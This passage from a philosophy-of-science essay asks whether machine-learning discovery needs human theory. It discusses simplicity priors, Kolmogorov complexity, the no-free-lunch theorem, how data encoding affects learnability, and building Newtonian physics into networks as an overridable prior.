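Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that real data tend to be simple in a similar way. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Fewer than one in a thousand possible strings of bits has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. If we treat all strings as equally likely, we therefore give almost all the weight to data with no pattern, whereas real datasets usually have a lot of structure.

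Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks designed for images could learn regularities in apparently unrelated kinds of data. Even untrained language models, with random weights, tended to produce simple sequences. These results suggest that one general preference for simplicity could be useful in many sciences, without anyone adjusting it for each one.

### Why an inductive bias need not be a human concept

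The no-free-lunch result shows that a learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. A preference for short programs is one such bias, but it doesn't include the concept of a protein or a planet. Andrews counts any prior choice of a class of models as a theoretical assumption. By that definition every learner needs theory, including the baby in David Silver's film, whose biases came from evolution. Needing theory in this broad sense does not confine a machine to the ideas of human scientists, and the no-free-lunch result doesn't show that learners need theory in the narrower sense of those scientists' concepts.

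Andrews could cite Norton and reply that a preference for simplicity works only where the facts about a subject favour it. This is true, but a learner can benefit from those facts even if nobody knows them. Engineers could try many networks on many datasets and keep the ones that predict well, without ever finding out why they do.

People need some reason to trust a network's results. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) draws on a distinction in philosophy between two views of what justifies a belief. On one view, we must be able to state our reasons for the belief. On the other, it is enough that a reliable process produced it, even if we can't explain how the process works. The second view makes it easier to accept a discovery from a network that nobody understands, but scientists still have to establish that the network is reliable. Oh requires them to test its results against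 experiments and existing knowledge of the field. So scientists may need human theory to check a discovery even if the network made it without any.

A stronger reply for Andrews is that simplicity depends on how people record the data. In the three-bit example, suppose the instrument records whether the first two bits differ, in place of the first bit itself. It records 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, followed by the second and third bits as before. No information is lost, because we can work out the first bit from the other two numbers. The five examples become

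000 → 0, 001 → 0, 110 → 0, 100 → 1, 101 → 1.

No rule that uses at most one of the recorded bits fits these answers. A learner whose only hypotheses are still one-bit rules and coin tosses must therefore attribute the answers to coin tosses. It can then do no better than 1.5 errors, compared with 0.3 before. This concept limit comes from a mismatch between how people recorded the data and which rules the learner treats as simple.

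Given enough examples, a learner that considered more complicated rules could overcome an awkward data format. A short, fixed program can translate one way of recording the bits into the other, so the format matters less as the data grows. Human framing of this kind should therefore be a smaller problem for a model trained on billions of readings than for the A-Lab, which tried a few hundred recipes.

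Convolutional networks also depend on how their data are arranged. They work well on images largely because neighbouring pixels record neighbouring points in the world. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would remove this advantage. An engineer who retrains a network on knee scans can ignore anatomy, but only because other people arranged the pixels and designed the network with that geometry in mind. Termine and colleagues are therefore right that the engineer may not need the theory of the particular field, but it does not follow that the network works without human knowledge.

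Termine and colleagues say that researchers can build excellent models without domain theory, so they think philosophers should now ask whether researchers ought to use it. But they judge models by their accuracy on data of the same kind as the training data, and the networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays also did better than chance on that sort of test. Some researchers think domain theory would make models more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, while others hope general-purpose methods will make it unnecessary.

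The experiments on planetary orbits give some support to using theory, because the network that recovered the law of gravity had Newton's laws of motion built in. But Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's physics predicts. A network that could only produce Newtonian orbits would have to fit this extra turning as an error or as the effect of an unseen planet, which some astronomers proposed in the nineteenth century. Researchers can reduce this risk by building theory in as a preference that enough evidence can override. Crystallographers already do this when they penalise unusual bond lengths without forbidding them.
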